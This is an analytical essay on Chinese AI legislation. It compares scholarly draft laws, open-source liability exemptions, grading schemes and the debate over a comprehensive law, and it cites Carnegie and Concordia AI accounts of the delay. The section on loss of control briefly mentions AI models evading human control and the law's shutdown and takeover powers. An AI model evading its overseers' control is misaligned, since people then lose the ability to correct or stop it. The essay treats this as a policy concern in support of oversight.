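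By contrast, if the paid service passes the thresholds for critical AI, the company has to register it, appoint a security officer and assess its risks every year. The start-up's app would probably count as critical too, because bad medical advice can endanger life, so the start-up would have to prove that it was not at fault. The app's advice could serve only as a reference for medical decisions. The company behind the model would normally share liability if it knew, or should have known, that the start-up was using the model illegally, but Article 90 removes this liability for open-source models. This exemption would be unnecessary if Article 95 already excluded all open-source models. It may be meant for open-source models that are not free, or the drafters may not have reconciled the two articles.

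Under the Zhejiang draft, the medical app would be presumed high-impact, and someone would have to assess whether this version of the model was reliable enough for the task. The start-up seems the natural party to do this because it chose the task. The test is harder to apply to the original release, because a general-purpose model has no single task. Sun told Red Star News that AI can analyse medical images quickly but that people should not hand difficult cases over to it entirely. Applied to the app, this view would favour letting it give routine information and sending hard cases to a doctor.

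The Hangzhou bill that the Zhejiang team studied in parallel may hint at the team's approach to open models. 黄 (2026) reported in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* that the bill has a separate chapter on open source, with exemptions from liability for open-source data and graded safety assessments, and would moderately widen the permitted use of copyrighted training data. But a city cannot change national copyright law, so a developer would still need a national rule to be safe from lawsuits outside Hangzhou.

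Courts have already moved towards protecting open-source developers. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained the Supreme People's Court's exemption by saying that these developers give their work away and cannot control what others do with it (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026)). The same reasoning supports Article 90, which concerns liability after harm occurs. It is a weaker argument for Article 95, which would also remove safety checks before release, when the developer still has full control.

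### Loss of control and other severe risks

The drafts address loss of control mostly in general terms. The CASS draft would make it a principle that humans can always supervise and control AI. Providers of systems on the negative list would have to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the system is running. The external supervisory body for foundation models is a further check, which is unusual because it begins during development.

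The draft by Zhang's group has an article on "general AI" (通用人工智能), defined as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that is usable in many fields. Developers would have to make it safe through "value alignment" (making a system's behaviour accord with human values) and other techniques, assess it regularly and report the results to regulators. The definition is loose enough to cover today's leading models, so these duties would not apply only to a future system that matches humans at everything. Under the draft, developers and providers of critical AI may also shut a system down in an emergency.

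The exclusions weaken these protections considerably. If a company releases its model as open source, the article on general AI does not apply, even though nobody can recall the model if it proves dangerous. The exclusion for "AI scientific research activities" might also cover a company's internal experiments before release, when a developer would first see signs that a model was evading control. The CASS draft handles this better because its permits and safety duties cover research and development.

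Zhang told Global Times that the draft could prevent security risks while guiding the industry's healthy development. Drafters from the CASS and Zhang groups discussed the same balance in a joint journal forum, Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). Its opening essay argues that safety and development depend on each other. That is a fair reason to put both aims in one law, but it does not explain why the law should not cover the most capable open models.

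Neither CASS version 1.0 nor Zhang's draft specifies a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that would require a developer to stop training or withhold a model. Regulators could add such limits through permits or technical standards. The Zhejiang draft would consider human takeover and control over a system's behaviour when setting its cognitive grade, which is useful for autonomous agents. But Sun's view that risk comes from mismatch rather than from a machine's power fits some dangers poorly. A capable and reliable model may suit a harmless task perfectly and still be dangerous if someone downloads it for a cyberattack. Banning that use would make the attack illegal but would not make the model harder to misuse.

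### Can the Zhejiang draft reduce the burden on companies?

Companies complain that they have to prove the same things repeatedly, go through too many procedures before launch, and bear costs that small firms can hardly afford. Scholars interviewed by Caixin said the Zhejiang draft has specific provisions for all three problems while protecting users' rights.

The grading system suggests how this could work. Sun presents fit as a common basis for supervision, access to particular uses and the allocation of responsibility. If regulators accepted one assessment for all three purposes, a company would not have to prepare a separate file for each. This would save work only if the assessment replaced some existing filings rather than adding to them.

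Grading could also reduce the number of systems that need approval before launch, because a low-impact tool would not need the same scrutiny as a system that diagnoses patients. Small firms would benefit if most of their products were in the lower grades. Sun also argues against scrapping a system that performs poorly, since its developer could move it to simpler work. Under a permit system, the developer might have to apply again or give up the product.

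However, the method may create new work. Four levels of capability, four of cognition and three of impact give 48 combinations, and a company would have to revisit its assessment whenever the version, use or environment changed. A large developer can employ a team for this, but a start-up that adapts someone else's model every few weeks may find it cheaper to comply with a simple list of forbidden and licensed uses.

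Sun answers the charge of restrictiveness by arguing that fit means finding the best match between a system and its work, and that rigid grades would soon be outdated because AI changes so quickly. Sun acknowledges that the draft still needs detail on how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how an assessment would affect liability under existing law. The team plans further versions.

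## Should China pass one comprehensive law or keep adding targeted rules?

In their drafts, the scholars assume that China should pass a general AI law, which is disputed. Few participants rule one out permanently, but most disagree about whether it should come before or after more targeted rules and how much it should cover.

People debating this question often confuse how much a text covers with its legal rank. A chapter on driverless cars in a traffic statute is narrow, but it ranks higher than a general AI rulebook from the internet regulator would. Many arguments for a comprehensive law are arguments for higher rank, which targeted statutes could also provide.

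### The case for waiting

The closest thing to an official argument for patience is a speech that Wang Hongyu, of the LAC's Research Office, gave at an internet law conference in Beijing on 11 July 2024. Geopolitechs called Wang the office's director, but MLex's *Top Chinese legislative official calls for cautious, phased approach to AI law* (2024) called Wang a division chief. That is a more junior post, so the speech may carry less weight than some readers assumed.

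Wang accepted that AI raises problems of copyright, liability, data protection and ethics, but warned against exaggerating them. Wang argued that too much caution could leave China behind its rivals, and that failing to develop was "the greatest insecurity" (不发展就是最大的不安全). As a warning, Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle and is often blamed for holding back the British car industry.

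Wang proposed moving in stages. Lawmakers and courts would apply existing law flexibly, for example to decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council would make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected vehicles. Short laws or amendments would deal with urgent problems. Wang still saw a role for a general law but would limit it to common and fundamental questions, because risk grades and liability need to differ between fields.

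Wang returned to the subject in a 2026 article in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. According to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026), Wang signalled new priorities in the article but kept to the earlier thinking. So at least one LAC official still favoured a gradual approach a few weeks before the State Council promised faster "comprehensive" legislation.

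In a Legal Daily interview, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, argues that targeted rules have already dealt with practical problems in algorithms, generative AI and facial recognition. Zhi says industries differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. Zhi adds that court cases and local experiments would give national drafters something to work from.

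Zhi thinks the right time for a unified law depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the current rules and supervision work. These are sensible conditions, but Zhi gives no test for when lawmakers understand enough. They are probably closest to understanding the rules and supervision, because regulators have enforced algorithm rules since 2022. They may never understand AI's development well enough while the technology keeps changing, so opponents of a law could use that condition to justify delaying it indefinitely.

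Other scholars make similar arguments. In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Southern People Weekly, 2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University argues for "moving fast in small steps" because the wider effects of something new may take ten years to appear. *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), which uses the same capability, cognition and task scheme as the Zhejiang draft, objects to strict, all-round regulation that treats AI as a single thing.

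Waiting also has a drawback. Several experts in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to control. The dilemma weakens Yao's argument most for risks where the first serious failure could be very damaging.

Companies have mostly favoured waiting. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) reports that in late 2024 industry leaders pointed to American chip restrictions and China's technological gap with the United States, and said existing laws and AI rules were enough. MLex thought lawmakers were receptive. But Zhi names unclear rules on data ownership and lawful training data as the most serious legal constraint on the industry, so some companies, such as developers that fear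 copyright lawsuits, could gain from legislation.

### The case for acting now

The low legal rank of China's AI rules limits how courts can use them. The 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily that a court can use those rules to judge how careful a company should have been, but cannot base a finding of copyright infringement directly on them. The Copyright Law has no article on training AI models. Zeng wants it amended, along with new judicial interpretations and guiding cases, none of which requires a general AI law.

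Even Zhi accepts part of the argument about legal rank. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include moving the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal level when the time is right.

Overlapping supervision is a better reason for a broad law. MLex reported that the internet, industry, technology, security and science regulators all have a role in AI and often pursue different agendas. Wang Yi (2026) argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice, and calls for a dedicated AI law. But the State Council has not used its existing power to divide the work by regulation, which suggests a disagreement that would carry over into any bill.

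Zhou Hui, who leads the team behind the CASS draft, makes the most urgent case. Around December 2025, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, summarised Zhou's essay in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Zhou calls the present system fragmented, with weak implementation and unclear authority, and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhou also argues that regulation would help China shape global rules. That is probably a minor motive for the government, because *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found that global leadership in AI governance was only a "nice-to-have" for Chinese policymakers.

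Zhou also wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This would fill a gap, because China's generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public and give regulators little power over a dangerous model still in development. But Zhou presents the safety valve as a step to take after a comprehensive law. If the danger is urgent, a short statute containing only that power might be quicker.

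Scholars broadly agree that China needs more AI legislation, but they agree less on whether it should pass a single law. In 2024, the editors who introduced the forum by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues wrote that the mainstream academic view favored faster AI legislation. By late 2025, Zhou acknowledged that the legal community had no consensus on whether China needed a comprehensive law.

Zhang Linghan, who led another of the drafts, did not commit to a timeline in Outlook Weekly's *AI立法地方探路* (2026). Zhang said in October that local AI laws were scouting the way for national ones, and that their final form and results were worth looking forward to. Zhang's remarks are compatible with either a national law next year or several more years of experiments.

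### A shorter general law

Some proposals try to get the benefits of a statute without regulating every use of AI. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University Law School, told Legal Daily that legislation should focus on a top-level framework with two layers. One would make everyone in the AI industry pay attention to important social values and rights. The other would set out who decides what, and by what procedure.

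Dai discussed what the law should contain but did not say when China should pass it. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) merges Dai's answers with Zhi's, so readers of the English version could wrongly credit Dai with the view that sector rules should come first.

A group at Nanjing University published a draft law of roughly this kind, the "AI Basic Law", on 9 April 2026. It is 13 pages long, while the CASS and Zhang drafts are around 30 pages each, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). It lists prohibited and high-risk uses, gives duties to developers, providers, deployers and users, and leaves the details to lower-ranking rules. Its lead author, Chen Kun, earlier proposed separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector to go with a basic law.

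The Nanjing approach partly addresses the objection that a statute would be too rigid, because ministries could update the details. The basic law would also give them the higher legal basis they need to impose duties. But Zhi's complaint about empty principles applies more strongly to this approach, since companies would still have to wait for lower-level rules to learn what they must do.

Liu Yanhong of China University of Political Science and Law also wants a middle course, in which several laws work together. Liu told Procuratorate Daily that a unified law does not suit such a fast-moving technology, while scattered laws cannot manage its risks systematically. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University would rather China keep revising and reinterpreting its existing branches of law. Li Shiliang, an NPC delegate who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, thinks China will need a comprehensive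 law in the long run but wants steady progress towards it.

### What have the targeted measures settled?

Since Wang's 2024 speech, China has used all the tools listed in it, including amendments, court guidance and local rules. The results are a fair test of the gradual approach.

The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, which requires the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and safety supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article puts AI governance into a statute and provides a basis for later rules, but sets no detailed duties for companies. It is doubtful whether one general article can support heavy new obligations, such as a permit to train a model.

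A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law had its first reading on 25 August 2026 and includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles. An autonomous car would have to pass a test on following traffic rules before going on the road. The Beijing News (2026) reported that if the car broke those rules while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation unless the company could prove that the automated system was not involved. Companies would also have to prevent the system from being switched on outside the conditions it was designed for.

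Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law told China Youth Daily (2026) that the existing law could not simply be applied to autonomous cars, because its rules assume a human driver. The draft would legally recognize these cars in a national statute for the first time. It leaves the details of compulsory insurance to the State Council. Responsibility for a traffic violation does not by itself determine who compensates an injured person.

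The Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026 fills part of the gap on compensation. When a car only assists its driver, the driver, manufacturer and seller share liability according to their responsibility, or equally if a court cannot separate their shares. The opinion also requires permission to create a digital human from someone's name, face or voice. Shen Weixing told CCTV News that the main worry during drafting was that new rules might hold back innovation. Like the rest of the opinion, these rules help courts apply existing law after a dispute arises. They do not create a regulator or require safety tests before a product's release.

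Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, and by October 2026 two provinces and six cities were working on new ones. Their drafts combine existing requirements on safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling, and Outlook Weekly describes a common framework emerging. Some drafts go beyond existing requirements. Jiangsu's would let people demand an understandable explanation of algorithmic decisions in fields such as health and finance, and Hangzhou's would act against employers who use AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs.

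Local officials and experts told the magazine that liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions still need national rules. A company operating in several provinces might also face different duties in each, which could add to the fragmentation Zhou describes.

MLex's *China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation* (December 2025) reported that the internet authorities were considering an interim set of AI rules while a full law remained on hold. Such a rulebook could make existing requirements easier to find and follow. But if the internet regulator issued it as a departmental rule, it would have the same weaknesses as existing departmental rules.

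The targeted approach has worked best for cars, where an outdated statute blocked a specific product. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that driverless cars cannot leave the lab until the law changes, so the state has to act first. For most other AI, regulators can let companies go ahead and step in when problems appear, which China's new Five-Year Plan calls "trigger-based regulation". This approach poorly suits the most capable general-purpose models, which fall within every ministry's field and whose worst failures regulators would want to prevent.

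### How Carnegie and Concordia AI explain the delay

In July 2023, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expected a draft law in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. Sheehan compared it with the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, a "capstone" that followed years of narrow internet rules. Even on the slowest timetable, revision would have ended by mid-2026, but no official draft had appeared by then. Sheehan had warned that there were no firm deadlines, and correctly predicted that narrow rules would keep coming.

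Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, attribute the delay to a wider turn towards growth. In their account, Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is healthy, and loosen it when they feel weak. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 convinced them that China had fallen behind. American chip controls, a property crisis and high youth unemployment added to the pressure to loosen control. Regulators softened the 2023 generative AI rules after scholars objected and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. China then put off the comprehensive law and adjusted its existing rules instead.

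This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The State Council first listed a draft AI law in June 2023, the same month that youth unemployment reached 21.3%. Economic weakness therefore did not stop the government from planning a law, though it may have made officials reluctant to push one through.

According to Singer and Sheehan, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 restored leaders' technological confidence while the economy remained weak. They thought this unusual combination would make policy harder to predict. The State Council dropped the named AI bill in May 2025 and did not promise comprehensive legislation until a year later. This sequence gives little support to the theory that confidence alone drove legislation, because the State Council should then have become more definite that spring, though confidence may have taken time to affect legislation.

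Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie paper, published before that renewed push, described the NDRC, the state planning agency, as a growing influence on AI policy and a rival to the internet regulator. That fits what happened in 2026, when NDRC officials made some of the clearest promises of an AI law. Their role suggests, though it does not prove, that the government now sees a law partly as a way to help the industry grow.

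Concordia AI has mostly described the shifting signals about a comprehensive law, and has done less to explain them. In late 2025, its newsletter, AI Safety in China, interpreted the NPC's vaguer plans as a sign that such a law was still possible but not urgent. By spring 2026, it saw "strong momentum" for one among legal scholars. The same spring issue also cited two state media articles from April that argued against a unified law, one of them because conditions were "not ripe".

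Concern about severe risks may have helped revive the law. In March, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) reported that AI safety had been included in a Five-Year Plan for the first time. On 29 June, a State Council meeting called for better systems for AI testing and certification. Trivium China interpreted this as preparation for controlling the release of models in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026). In September, according to AI Safety in China, the country's AI regulator highlighted loss of control and biological risks from AI.

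Most of that evidence came after the State Council's May plan, so it shows growing concern better than it explains the plan's wording. As recently as November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Severe risks were probably one reason for the renewed push, but nothing published so far shows they were the main one.
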